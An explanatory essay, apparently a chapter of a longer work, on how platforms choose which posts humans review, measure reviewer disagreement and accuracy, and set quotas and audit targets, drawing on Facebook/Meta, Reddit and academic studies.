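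Another formula multiplied a post's predicted views by an extra weight if the post seemed to be about civic matters, health or COVID-19. In the simulation, a weight of four produced at least half of the possible gain in coverage of these topics, with a modest loss of coverage overall. Somebody had to choose those three topics, and posts about anything else became less likely to be reviewed.

Makhijani and colleagues compared changes partly by "review value", the bad experiences that a review prevents relative to its cost. They describe it as depending on predicted views, severity and review time. This is a sensible way to find harmful posts, but saving a harmless post from removal may add little to the measure. The calculation with L and R would count both catching harmful posts and saving harmless ones.

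*Bandits for online calibration* (Avadhanula and colleagues, 2022), by several of the same researchers, describes how to update scores as new decisions come in. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses between options and learns only from the results of the ones it picks, just as a platform learns about a post only if someone reviews it. A contextual bandit also uses observable information about each case, such as a post's features. Lykouris and Weng's *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) describes the 2022 system as using two thresholds and optimistic estimates, which add a margin for uncertainty and so favour reviewing kinds of post with little data.

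These accounts describe Facebook several years before Meta began handing much of the review to language models. As long as careful review is limited, someone still has to decide who waits and which mistakes to count.

### The most doubtful posts or the worst ones

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of choosing comments for review. One picks the comments most likely to be toxic. The other picks those with the highest uncertainty, calculated as p(1 − p), where p is the model's estimated probability that a comment is toxic. Uncertainty is greatest at p = 0.5, so reviewers see comments with an even chance of being toxic first and near-certain insults last.

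Researchers trained several versions of BERT, an early language model, on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They then tested each version on more Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 English-language news sites. Each version passed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments to a simulated reviewer who always gave the correct label, and decided the rest itself.

They measure the choice by its review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. The accuracy of the whole system is the model's accuracy plus the fraction of comments reviewed times the review efficiency. For example, if the model is right 92% of the time, people review 10% of the comments, and review efficiency is 40%, the system reaches 96%. If people only confirm what the model would have done, accuracy stays at 92%.

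Kivlichan and colleagues report that choosing by uncertainty gave better overall results with every model they tried. It raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. It also raised the system's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, by about 0.01. On the Wikipedia comments, that AUROC gain was larger than the gain from any change to the model itself.

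Choosing by uncertainty lost its advantage in efficiency when people could review a large share of the comments. The models wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones, so a reviewer who worked far enough down the list of flagged comments found many mistakes. This happened sooner on the news sites, where only 2.5% of comments were toxic, compared with 9.6% on Wikipedia. Even then, the overall system did better when it chose by uncertainty.

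This result depends on software being allowed to remove comments automatically. If only a person can remove them, every unreviewed comment stays up and a perfect review prevents an expected loss of pL, which increases with p, so it makes sense to review the most likely violations first. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that such platforms try reviewing a mixture of toxic and uncertain comments. Their formula also assumes the two mistakes are equally bad. With L = 10 and R = 4, the best comments to review would be those with p around 0.29 rather than 0.5.

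Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, made a similar comparison by applying a method that lawyers use to find relevant documents for a lawsuit. They trained a simple classifier on one example from the category and one from outside it, then added the correct labels for 100 or 200 posts at a time, retraining after each batch. They tried choosing the posts at random, by highest score and by greatest uncertainty, and counted how many posts a person would have to read under each approach to find 80% of the violations.

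Choosing the highest-scoring posts and choosing the most uncertain ones both beat random selection, and Yang and colleagues estimate the savings at 20–55% across a range of conditions. For Wikipedia attacks, which made up 13% of the comments, choosing by uncertainty was clearly best because the highest-scoring comments were too similar to teach the classifier much. When only about 0.2% of comments belonged to the category, the two methods did about equally well because even the highest-scoring comments were uncertain.

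Both experiments show that a platform can gain a lot by choosing better which posts humans review, though both are old and used complete sets of existing labels in place of working reviewers. But a middling score still doesn't show why a post is doubtful. Kivlichan and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from gaps in the training data, such as an unfamiliar spelling, from uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the people who labelled the comments, but their formula combines the two into one number.

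### When the queue gets longer

The calculation with fixed thresholds leaves out the delay that one review causes for other posts. Lykouris and Weng built a model that includes this delay. In each time period, a post may arrive, and the platform decides whether to keep or remove it for now, whether to add it to the review queue, and which waiting post a person should read next.

Each post has a type, which is everything the software can observe about it, and a harm per period, which only a human can see. The software therefore has to rely on the average harm of posts of that type and on how much their harm varies. If a post's harm is positive, the platform should remove it, and if the harm is negative, removing the post would be a loss.

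Keeping a post of a given type has an expected loss in each period, and so does removing it. The smaller of these, r, is the loss the platform can't avoid without a review. If every post has either harm L or value R, r is min(pL, (1 − p)R), as before. People eventually stop looking at a post, so Lykouris and Weng multiply r by the post's lifetime ℓ, the number of periods for which it matters. An immediate and correct review would prevent an expected loss of rℓ.

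A threshold on average harm can select the wrong posts for review even when reviewers have plenty of time. Suppose every post of one type has a harm of 0.1. The average is close to the borderline, but review would be useless because removal is always correct. In another type, half the posts have a harm of 10 and half have a value of 6. The average harm is 2, so the software removes them all, although half are worth keeping. A platform that reviews only borderline averages would review the first type and skip the second.

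The number of posts and reviewers also changes through the day, so the range should narrow when a long queue would otherwise build up, as during an election debate, and widen when reviewers would otherwise have too little to do, as at night. For example, if the delay to other posts doubles the cost of a review from 1 to 2, the range should shrink from 0.10–0.75 to 0.20–0.50, as in the earlier table.

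Lykouris and Weng use a simple example to show how badly a fixed threshold can do. One post arrives every period, and the only reviewer takes about two periods to finish each one. Because the posts are all of the same type, a fixed threshold must send either all of them to the reviewer or none. If it sends none, the platform misses the chance to review about half of them. If it sends them all, about 500 are waiting after 1,000 periods, and the queue keeps growing until most reviews come too late to matter.

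Their solution, which they call BACID, is to review a post if

βrℓ ≥ Q,

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The left side grows with the avoidable loss, and the right side stands for the delay. The constant β is 1/√(Kℓmax), where K is the number of types and ℓmax is the longest lifetime.

If there are two types of post, each with a lifetime of 200 periods, β is 0.05. When r is 1, a post joins the queue if ten or fewer of its type are waiting, and when r is 0.2, the limit is two. During a rush, the less valuable reviews drop out first, and they return when the queue gets shorter. The platform doesn't have to predict how many posts or reviewers there will be. For each free reviewer, it picks the type with the most waiting posts, adjusted for how quickly people can review them, and takes the oldest post of that type.

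Lykouris and Weng measure performance by average regret, the extra cost per period compared with an ideal system that has the same reviewers but no waiting costs. The ideal system can share reviewers' time within a window of w periods. BACID's regret is at most on the order of

w√(Kℓmax) + K.

A fixed rule can have regret proportional to ℓmax. If posts matter for 100 times as long, the rule's worst-case regret grows 100-fold, while the main part of BACID's bound grows only tenfold. No rule could do much better than BACID as lifetimes grow, because Lykouris and Weng also describe a setting in which every deterministic rule that stays the same over time has a regret of at least √ℓmax/6.

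They then simulated 500,000 periods in which the platform alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. All five alternatives did much worse, including one that was given the changes in arrivals and staffing in advance but did not use the actual length of the queue.

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) extends the use of feedback to adjusting a mixture of interventions as conditions on the platform change. In two simulated scenarios, this approach produced lower overall losses than the alternatives and recovered better after a sudden shock. These results also support adapting to conditions, although simulations can't show how a platform's own users and reviewers would react.

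A more serious limitation is that Lykouris and Weng assume the human reviewer always sees the exact harm of a post and corrects any wrong decision. They acknowledge that imperfect reviewers are an open problem. Our greeting with the slur may have no exact harm to see, because anyone who assigns it a single number has to decide how much each group member's reaction counts. Once someone has made that decision, the model can help a platform use reviewers' time well.

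### Learning only from reviewed posts

So far we have assumed that the average harm of each type is known. In practice the software has to estimate these averages from reviewers' decisions, and reviewers see only the posts the software chooses. Learning from these unrepresentative cases is called selective sampling.

A common way to deal with limited data is to be optimistic. For each type of post, the software uses the highest avoidable loss that is still plausible given the reviews so far. A type with few reviews gets a high estimate, so its posts are more likely to be reviewed. As more labels come in, the estimate moves towards the true value. Lykouris and Weng show that this approach can fail completely when posts compete for reviewers.

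In one example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts stay relevant for longer, so reviewing one does more good, and their queue is always longer than the video queue. As a result, reviewers only get text. The software gets no labels for videos, so it keeps its initial estimate of zero harm and leaves them all up.

Their simulation of a similar case ran for 100,000 periods, and videos made up 40% of arrivals after the first 5,000. By these figures, about 38,000 videos would have arrived, around 36,000 of them harmful. Reviewers saw none of the videos. If the software had removed posts by default and most videos had been harmless, it would likewise have removed the harmless ones without review.

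Reviewing text made the best use of each moment, but it didn't account for how labeling one video could improve decisions about later ones. Lykouris and Weng's second algorithm, OLBACID, therefore adds a separate queue for learning. A post can enter it if the plausible values for its type's average harm extend well to both sides of zero, so that it is unclear whether to keep or remove posts of that type. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it can hold only one at a time, so learning can't take up all their time.

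This brings the regret down to roughly √(Kℓmax) + Kℓmax/√T after T periods, leaving out logarithms and the window w. The second term comes from having to learn, and it shrinks as T grows. Real posts come in far too many types to learn about one by one, so a third version learns from their features and groups posts by how long they take to review. It assumes that each feature adds to or subtracts from the expected costs in a fixed way, which is a strong assumption for language because a slur and a friendly tone together can mean something that neither means alone.

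All the learning results also assume that the distribution of harm within a type never changes. A rule change like Meta's in January 2025 would break this assumption immediately. A type with thousands of outdated labels would then look too well understood to enter the learning queue.

### Posts that never look doubtful

OLBACID can find types of post with too few labels, but it can't find a new type that looks like an old one. Suppose a community starts using an insult as an affectionate greeting. If the software's features don't capture the difference, it will group the greetings with thousands of earlier insults. The score will be high and the estimate will look precise, so the posts will be removed without human review.

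Kivlichan and colleagues warn that a model that relies too much on particular words can be confidently wrong about reclaimed slurs and about posts that quote abuse in order to oppose it. They also found that the basic BERT model performed much worse on comments from news sites (AUROC 0.78) than on comments from Wikipedia (0.97), and that its uncertainty was a somewhat poorer guide to its mistakes on the news sites.

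The model's accuracy rose from 92% to 96%. Toxic comments were so rare on the news sites that a program that labeled every comment harmless would have been right more than 97% of the time. A platform that tracked only accuracy could have thought the model was doing better. Training with more emphasis on difficult examples improved the model's ability to separate toxic from harmless comments but made its uncertainty scores even less useful for finding errors.

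One remedy is to have people check some posts regardless of score. Makhijani and colleagues describe sending reviewers a sample of what Facebook's classifiers had flagged. A random sample of all posts would also catch harmful ones that classifiers had left up with high confidence, but it finds rare posts slowly. If one post in 100,000 uses the new greeting, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. Languages with hardly any reviewers will have the smallest samples and the longest waits.

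A reviewer who finds the greeting can correct its label if the rule already allows it. But a score reflects how certain the classifier is about which label the rule requires, so it doesn't help find posts where the label is clear but the rule is questionable. A classifier trained on Facebook's old threat test would give a very high score to the joke about strangling a brother with his headphones, and any reviewer applying the test would confirm the label. Unless the writer complained, the joke would probably never reach anyone with the authority to make an exception.

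## Measuring disagreement between reviewers

The experiments with simulated reviewers assumed that a person always gives the right answer. A platform can roughly estimate how wrong this assumption is by showing the same posts to two reviewers and measuring how often they agree.

Suppose two reviewers look at the same 1,000 posts and each removes 100 of them. Both remove the same 50 posts, and both leave up another 850, so they agree on 90% of the posts. But each reviewer also removes 50 posts that the other leaves up, so a post removed by one reviewer has an even chance of being left up by the other.

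Much of the 90% would have come about by chance. If both reviewers had picked their 100 posts at random, they would both have removed about 10 and both left up about 810, so they would have agreed on 82%. Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

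Raw agreement overstates reviewers' consistency most when nearly all content is harmless. According to Meta's *Modeling contextual uncertainty in crowdsourcing using Gaussian processes*, violations often make up less than 0.1% of content. If two reviewers each removed 0.1% of a random sample but never the same post, they would agree on 99.8% of the sample, but their kappa would be slightly below zero.

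Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on the mix of posts as well as on the reviewers. The table shows two reviewers who each judge 95% of harmless posts and 95% of forbidden posts correctly, and who make their mistakes independently.

| Share of posts that break the rule | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 82.8% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 88.9% | 0.14 |

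A platform that tracked kappa alone could conclude that its reviewers had become much worse when only the queue had changed.

Neither number measures whether the reviewers are right. Two reviewers who followed Facebook's old threat test, for example, would have agreed on the headphones joke, and both would have been wrong. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023), from the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, therefore recommends checking ratings against trusted answers as well as against each other, but adds that good trusted answers are sometimes impossible to get.

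### Slips, habits and values

A tired reviewer might remove a friendly greeting that contains a slur because she missed its tone, and she might leave it up if she saw it again tomorrow. A strict reviewer might remove it because he removes nearly every post with a listed slur, and he would do the same tomorrow. A reviewer who belongs to the group the slur targets might remove it because she thinks the word demeans people like her, whoever uses it. More sleep wouldn't change her mind, and training might change her decision without changing what she thinks.

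So disagreement can come from random slips, from steady differences between reviewers, or from a real conflict of values. Kappa counts them all alike.

A platform could find slips by giving reviewers some of the same posts twice, a few weeks apart. A reviewer who presses the wrong button on 5% of posts at random will contradict herself on about 9.5% of the repeated posts. Steady differences show up when one reviewer removes far more than colleagues who see similar posts. A strict habit is harder to tell from a considered view, since both are stable. One clue is whether the reviewer changes the decision after someone explains the rule.

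Facebook researchers Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*, treat bias as a trait of the individual reviewer. They use "noise" for both simple mistakes caused by fatigue or pressure and the effects of subjective or ambiguous guidelines. A conflict of values could be classed as either bias or noise, and both terms suggest a fault to correct.

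### Disputes on Reddit

Reddit communities can publish their moderation logs. Volunteers moderate these communities with help from bots, many of which remove comments containing a listed word. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) covers five years of logs from 24 communities, with 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 people and 67 bots. It counts a case as disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same comment. In one example, a bot removes a comment, a moderator restores it and another moderator removes it again.

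Disputed cases account for 13.5% of all actions but at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments in the logs. Every disputed case has at least two actions, while an undisputed one may have only one, so the 578,251 actions in disputed cases can belong to at most about 289,000 comments. Alipour and colleagues describe the 13.5% as one case in seven, which is therefore too high.

In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human acted last. Usually the bot removed a comment and a person restored it. One bot removed a comment about body fat because the writer called himself a "europoor", which was on a list of racist terms. Another bot, which searched for "tren" to enforce a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment containing the word "entrenched". Both cases are logged as disputes, although the second was a keyword-matching error rather than a conflict of values.

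Only 8% of the sequences ran from one human to another. But the exact share of disputes without a bot is uncertain, because Alipour and colleagues also report that 54% of the actions in disputed cases belong to cases with only human moderators. Both figures can be right only if those cases average nearly 28 actions each, which is hard to believe.

Across 11,587 pairs in which one human moderator reversed another, the moderator who reversed the decision had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. That may be right, but 51 days is a small difference when some of the moderators joined in 2012. Senior moderators may also prevail because juniors don't dare to reverse the decision again. Alipour and colleagues treat the last action as correct, so they can't separate better judgment from greater authority.

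Moderators or bots gave usable reasons for 594,000 comments. Excluding decisions about whole threads, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (users of one community descending on another to disrupt it) were also more common in disputed cases. Rules about format caused little disagreement. Whether a comment counts as trolling or brigading depends heavily on the writer's intent, so some of these moderators may have disagreed because they lacked facts rather than because their values differed.

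Alipour and colleagues then gave 24,000 of the cases to six language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Llama 70B. Each model saw the comment and the community's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The table gives the range of macro-F1 scores for matching the final decision. Macro-F1 averages performance on approvals and removals, so a model can't do well by always giving the more common answer. A perfect model would score 1. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 if approvals and removals were equally common.

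| Type of case | Scores of the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.56–0.60 |
| Undisputed, with a bot involved | 0.38–0.51 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.39–0.52 |

The models did clearly worse when humans disagreed with each other, but only slightly worse when humans corrected a bot. They did just as badly on undisputed cases involving a bot, so human disagreement can't be the whole explanation. Bots sometimes remove comments because the author's account is new, for example, which the models couldn't see. Even the best scores in the table are poor, which suggests that the models often lacked information the moderators had.

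Another test points the same way. Alipour and colleagues trained a classifier on the comments and measured how much the text helped it to predict the final decision:

PVI = log₂ p(decision, given the text) − log₂ p(decision, without the text).

A positive value means the text helped, and a negative value means it was misleading. Comments that humans disagreed on generally had lower values than undisputed comments handled only by humans. One comment that moderators eventually removed read, "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". Its value was −2.9, meaning the classifier gave removal only about a 7% chance. Nothing in the sentence looks like a violation, so the reason for removal was presumably elsewhere, perhaps in the rest of the thread.

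Alipour and colleagues suggest that better models may not be enough. All six models in the study are now small or old, but a much better one would still struggle if it saw only the comment. A model that could also read the thread and the author's history might do a lot better, but the study didn't test that.

The logs are also limited to volunteer moderators in communities that chose to publish them, most of which are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The study excludes everything after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It also can't measure how often two moderators would disagree if both judged every comment independently, because the logs contain 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments, which means more than 80% of the comments had only one recorded action.

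### Estimating mistakes without an answer key

A company that pays its reviewers can send the same post to several of them. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by Facebook researchers, describes a typical process in which a platform removes a post if multiple reviewers agree that it breaks the rules. But a simple vote gives every reviewer the same weight, even though some are better than others.

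Suppose half the posts in a queue break the rule. One reviewer is right 95% of the time, and two careless colleagues are each right 60% of the time. The careful reviewer leaves a post up and the other two remove it. If the post breaks the rule, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. If it's harmless, the chance is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. The post therefore has only about an 11% chance of breaking the rule, although the majority voted to remove it.

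This calculation requires an accuracy figure for each reviewer, which is awkward when nobody has a list of right answers. In 2020 Facebook described a system called CLARA, for Confidence of Labels and Raters, that estimates the answers and the accuracies together. It extends a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. COSI 230B's *Annotator Reliability & Label Noise (II)* (2025), a set of lecture slides, explains the basic method:

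1. Assume for now that the majority is right about every post.
2. Count how often each reviewer differs from those answers, separately for posts that seem to break the rule and posts that seem harmless.
3. Use these error rates to weight the votes, as in the example above, and work out better answers.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

CLARA randomly samples many plausible combinations of answers and error rates, which also lets it estimate how certain each answer is. It can count a classifier's score as another opinion. If the first reviews leave too much doubt, Facebook requests another one. Nguyen and colleagues report that this reduced the number of reviews in production by up to 20% compared with majority voting. Their published chart of accuracy against the number of reviews uses simulated answers and mistakes, so it is weaker evidence that the decisions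 were better.

Reviewers' error rates also matter for measuring prevalence, the share of posts that break a rule. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and reviewers are wrong 1% of the time, they will label about 1.1% of a random sample as violations, eleven times the true figure. A platform that knows the error rates can correct for this, but small errors in the correction have large effects. If it believed that reviewers wrongly flagged 0.9% of permitted posts when the true figure was 1%, it would estimate prevalence at 0.2%, twice the actual level. Meta reduces the problem by sampling more heavily from posts that a classifier flags as likely violations.

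*CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020), the research paper on the system, claims that its estimates of violation rates are robust to changes in reviewer quality. Yet Meta later attributed several increases in measured prevalence to better training of reviewers. Meta may not have applied CLARA to those figures, or the training may have changed many reviewers in the same way, which a method of this kind can't easily detect. If every reviewer misses the same type of violation, their answers agree and give the model no evidence of a mistake.

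Facebook's researchers had also noticed that people made more mistakes on difficult posts, but CLARA assumed that a reviewer's error rates were the same for easy and hard ones. Other models, such as the one in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024), try to separate a reviewer's accuracy and bias from the difficulty of the item. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes Theodon, Meta's follow-up to CLARA, which lets each reviewer's accuracy vary with the classifier's score. Items in Theodon's data typically have three labels or fewer.

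The public data used to test Theodon included 4,999 sentences from film reviews that online workers had labelled as positive or negative. With three labels per sentence, Theodon scored 0.96 out of 1 for ranking the positive sentences above the negative ones, and majority voting scored 0.89. The comparison is a little unfair to majority voting, which gives only a yes or no and so can't rank sentences finely.

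The most prolific worker in that dataset made mistakes similar to the classifier's. This worker was more likely to label a sentence positive when the classifier scored it highly, whether or not it was positive. If moderators resemble this worker, human reviewers will often repeat the software's mistakes, and review will be worth paying for over a narrower range of scores.

The 2022 paper simulates the errors of Meta's reviewers, starting from an assumed accuracy of 80%, so it doesn't show how often they are actually wrong. Meta's public estimate that roughly one removal in ten is a mistake covers decisions by software as well as by people.

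All these models assume that each post has a true label. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020), which introduces software for the Dawid–Skene model, sensibly qualifies this assumption with "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". Suppose seven out of ten reviewers always leave up greetings like ours and the other three always remove them because they find the word degrading. The model would normally classify the greetings as harmless and treat the three reviewers as prone to removing harmless posts. It would then give less weight to their other removals, including any where they were right and the majority had missed something.

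### What more opinions can fix

Platforms have several ways to reduce disagreement, and all of them can make a conflict of values harder to see.

| Remedy | Random slips | Steady differences | Conflicts of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reviewers and a majority vote | Reduces them | Averages out personal habits but keeps shared ones | Hides the minority's view |
| Votes weighted by estimated accuracy | Reduces them | Reduces the effect of personal habits | Treats the minority's view as error |
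| Calibration sessions | Does little | Reduces those that come from misreading a rule | Hides them behind an agreed answer |
| Expert adjudication | Corrects those that lead to a disagreement | Corrects some, if the expert knows the rule better | Replaces the reviewers' choice with the expert's |

Majority voting works well against slips. If three reviewers each slip on 10% of posts, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all learned the same wrong reading of the rule, they will make the same mistakes and the extra reviews will waste money.

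When reviewers disagree about values, majority voting makes decisions more consistent without making the reviewers agree. Suppose that, after careful thought, 60% of reviewers would leave the greeting up and 40% would remove it. One reviewer chosen at random would leave it up 60% of the time, a panel of five about 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. Large panels would therefore nearly always reach the same decision, although 40% of reviewers would still think it was wrong.

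In a calibration session, reviewers judge the same sample posts and then compare their answers with a trainer's. This should help a reviewer who has misunderstood the exception for slurs people use about themselves, but it won't help much with slips at the end of a shift. A reviewer who finds such a slur degrading even as a greeting can learn to leave the post up, and the job may require this. But the platform then loses a sign that some people object to its rule, unless it records the objection elsewhere.

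Expert adjudication is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for cases where reviewers disagree. If two reviewers each independently misjudge 10% of posts, they will disagree on 18%, and an expert can settle these. The expert won't see the 1% that both misjudged. When reviewers disagree about values, expertise in the rules doesn't by itself give the expert a better claim to decide.

A platform can also keep a record of how its reviewers split. If six left a post up and four removed it, the platform's classifier can learn to give similar posts a middling score and send them to a person. The split alone doesn't show whether the reviewers were tired or had opposite values, so someone has to ask them.

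### Whose judgments count

If a vote settles conflicts of values, the result depends on who gets to vote. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content. For each of 33 kinds, a participant said how much they would fine someone for posting it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. This gave roughly 100 answers per kind in each country.

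The countries agreed most on the most and least severe kinds of content and disagreed most on those in the middle. Content involving children and other vulnerable groups generally ranked as very severe, and every country ranked clickbait last or second to last. Rankings were most widely spread for the sale of marijuana. For sexualised content about minors and for depictions of self-injury, the highest and lowest country rankings were 45 places apart. Brazil's ranking was similar to the United States', and India's was similar to the Philippines', while Egypt and Turkey each formed a group of their own.

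Some of this disagreement is probably noise. On the American scale, each kind of content was only about 3% more severe than the one ranked just below it, a difference too small to detect reliably with 100 answers. A gap of 10 places may therefore mean little, but a gap of 45 places corresponds to nearly a fourfold difference in severity, which is much harder to dismiss as noise.

The results also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When asked about fines and spending, American participants rated child exploitation imagery almost 15 times as severe as clickbait. When they rated how upsetting each was on a five-point scale, the ratio was only 1.9. A platform that used such surveys to set L, the harm from leaving up a forbidden post, would get very different thresholds depending on which question it used.

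People within one country disagree too. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) analysed the opinions of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, an anonymous message board. When different groups judged the same comments, women wanted to remove 33% of them and men 30%. Asian respondents wanted to remove 39%, Black respondents 35% and Hispanic respondents 33%, all more than white respondents. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents wanted to remove 33%, and other respondents 31%.

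Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from these respondents. For each comment, one random team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. Chen and Lee measured how much these removals reduced the toxicity each group perceived. When the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. LGB people received less protection than others until they made up about 40% of the team, far above their share of the population.

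Majority voting made this worse. When five moderators voted on each comment, LGB moderators had to make up about 70% of the team for LGB people to get equal protection, and Black moderators about 60% for Black people to get as much protection as white people. A minority on a team loses most votes on which it disagrees with everyone else, so a team that exactly matches the population can still regularly overrule the same people.

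The simulation has important limits, and Chen and Lee don't present it as an estimate of what happens on any real platform. The respondents gave their own opinions, while paid reviewers apply detailed rules that should reduce such differences. The results are therefore probably more relevant to user reports, volunteer moderation, and classifiers trained on the opinions of online workers. The measure of protection also counts only the toxicity removed, not the harmless comments lost, so a group could be well protected by this measure and still lose many of its own jokes and greetings.

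The size of the effect is also surprising, because women and men differed by only three percentage points in how much they wanted to remove. They may have wanted to remove different comments, which an average would hide. It would be worth repeating the simulation with toxicity ratings from people who had no part in the removal decisions.

A platform could examine some of this disagreement itself by comparing how reviewers from different groups decide the same posts. Outsiders mostly can't because, according to Chen and Lee, platforms rarely disclose the demographic makeup of their moderation teams or how they weight people's judgments in automated systems.

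## Setting quotas and accuracy targets

A reviewer's decision also depends on how long she has to make it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 report by Paul Barrett that put a moderator's workload at 600 to 800 items a day. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, she would have 36 to 48 seconds for each item.

### Seconds per decision

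In Hyderabad, contractors who checked Facebook and Instagram for nudity each viewed 2,000 posts on a busy day, according to The Star's *Some Facebook content reviewers in India complain of low pay, high pressure* (2019). The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators in India routinely got around 1,500 items per shift, many of them from other continents.

| Items in an eight-hour shift | Seconds per item | With an hour of breaks |
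|---|---|---|
| 600 | 48 | 42 |
| 800 | 36 | 32 |
| 1,500 | 19 | 17 |
| 2,000 | 14 | 13 |

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, cite earlier research that gives a similar range of 10 to 30 seconds. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, which draws on 38 interviews in India, mentions decisions made within a few seconds. That may be enough time to judge a photo of a naked person. But someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 17 seconds just to read about 68 words, which leaves no time to think about them or look at the rest of the thread.

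Video targets have risen too, at least in some places. In UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, a moderator in Tunisia says that daily targets more than doubled in a year and that the team watched videos at double or triple speed to keep up. Moderators at one site had to follow two streams of content at once. The union surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than forty. People with complaints may have been more likely to take part, so the findings are better evidence that such targets exist than of how common they are. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) also describes "gruelling targets" at contractors for firms like Meta and TikTok, but gives no figures.

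Dividing the length of a shift by the number of items reviewed can overstate the time spent on each item. In *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) describes a reviewer in Phoenix who handled up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Reviewing them all would take less than three hours and twenty minutes, so he must have spent much of his shift on other things.

An average also leaves room for slower decisions. A manager at the same site told Newton that most of what reviewers saw was very mild. If 1,350 of 1,500 posts take ten seconds each, a reviewer with an hour of breaks has 78 seconds for each of the other 150. She could give our greeting another minute, but she would have to make up the time elsewhere. She also doesn't know in the morning how many hard posts she will get that day.

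### Agreeing with the auditor

Miguel worked for Cognizant, a contractor that Facebook had told to put accuracy above every other measure. Facebook chose 50 or 60 of his roughly 1,500 weekly decisions at random. A Cognizant auditor judged the same posts, and Facebook's own staff checked some of the auditor's decisions. A decision counted as an error if the auditor disagreed with it, or if Miguel correctly removed a post but chose the wrong reason.

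The accuracy target was 95%, and the Phoenix site was reaching about 92%. Cognizant's reviewers in Tampa had a target of 98%, which many apparently couldn't meet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019).

With so few audits, luck can strongly affect a reviewer's score. If an auditor checks 55 decisions in a week, three errors lower the score to 94.5%. A reviewer who agrees with auditors 97% of the time in the long run would miss the target in about 23% of weeks, while one who agrees only 92% of the time would still meet it in about 17%. If Cognizant pooled four weeks of audits, the better reviewer would miss the target less than 4% of the time.

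A bigger problem is that reviewers learn to match the auditors instead of applying the rule. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 greetings that contain a listed slur, and the rule allows 70 of them. The auditors are nervous about slurs and remove 80 of the 100, paying little attention to context. The reviewer reads the thread each time and gets 85 right, but she agrees with the auditors on only about 42. After losing points for a few weeks, she starts removing every such greeting. She now agrees with the auditors on 80, which almost doubles her score on these posts, but she gets only 30 right.

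If the auditors are right, moderators who learn to predict them are learning the rule, which is probably what happens most of the time. Predicting the auditors goes wrong when they share a mistake or when the rule doesn't settle the case. Miguel told Newton that the accuracy number was "fake" because if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct.

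A reviewer with poor judgment can still get a high overall score because hard posts are a small part of the queue. If 90% of her posts are obvious and she gets all of those right, she can toss a coin for the rest and still expect to score 95%. Kappa would subtract some of this easy agreement, but Facebook set its target for raw agreement.

Reviewers in Phoenix also had to guess which version of the rules the auditor was using. Official changes usually came every other Wednesday, and smaller instructions came almost daily, often through an internal version of Facebook that didn't show posts in chronological order. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction appeared at the top of their feed.

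A reviewer could dispute an error by asking the auditor to change the decision, which the staff called "getting the point back". Since a score below 95 put their jobs at risk, reviewers had good reason to dispute every error. Cognizant later required them to get a subject matter expert's approval before disputing an error. They could eventually appeal to Facebook, but Facebook had a backlog and sometimes didn't answer before Cognizant fired the reviewer.

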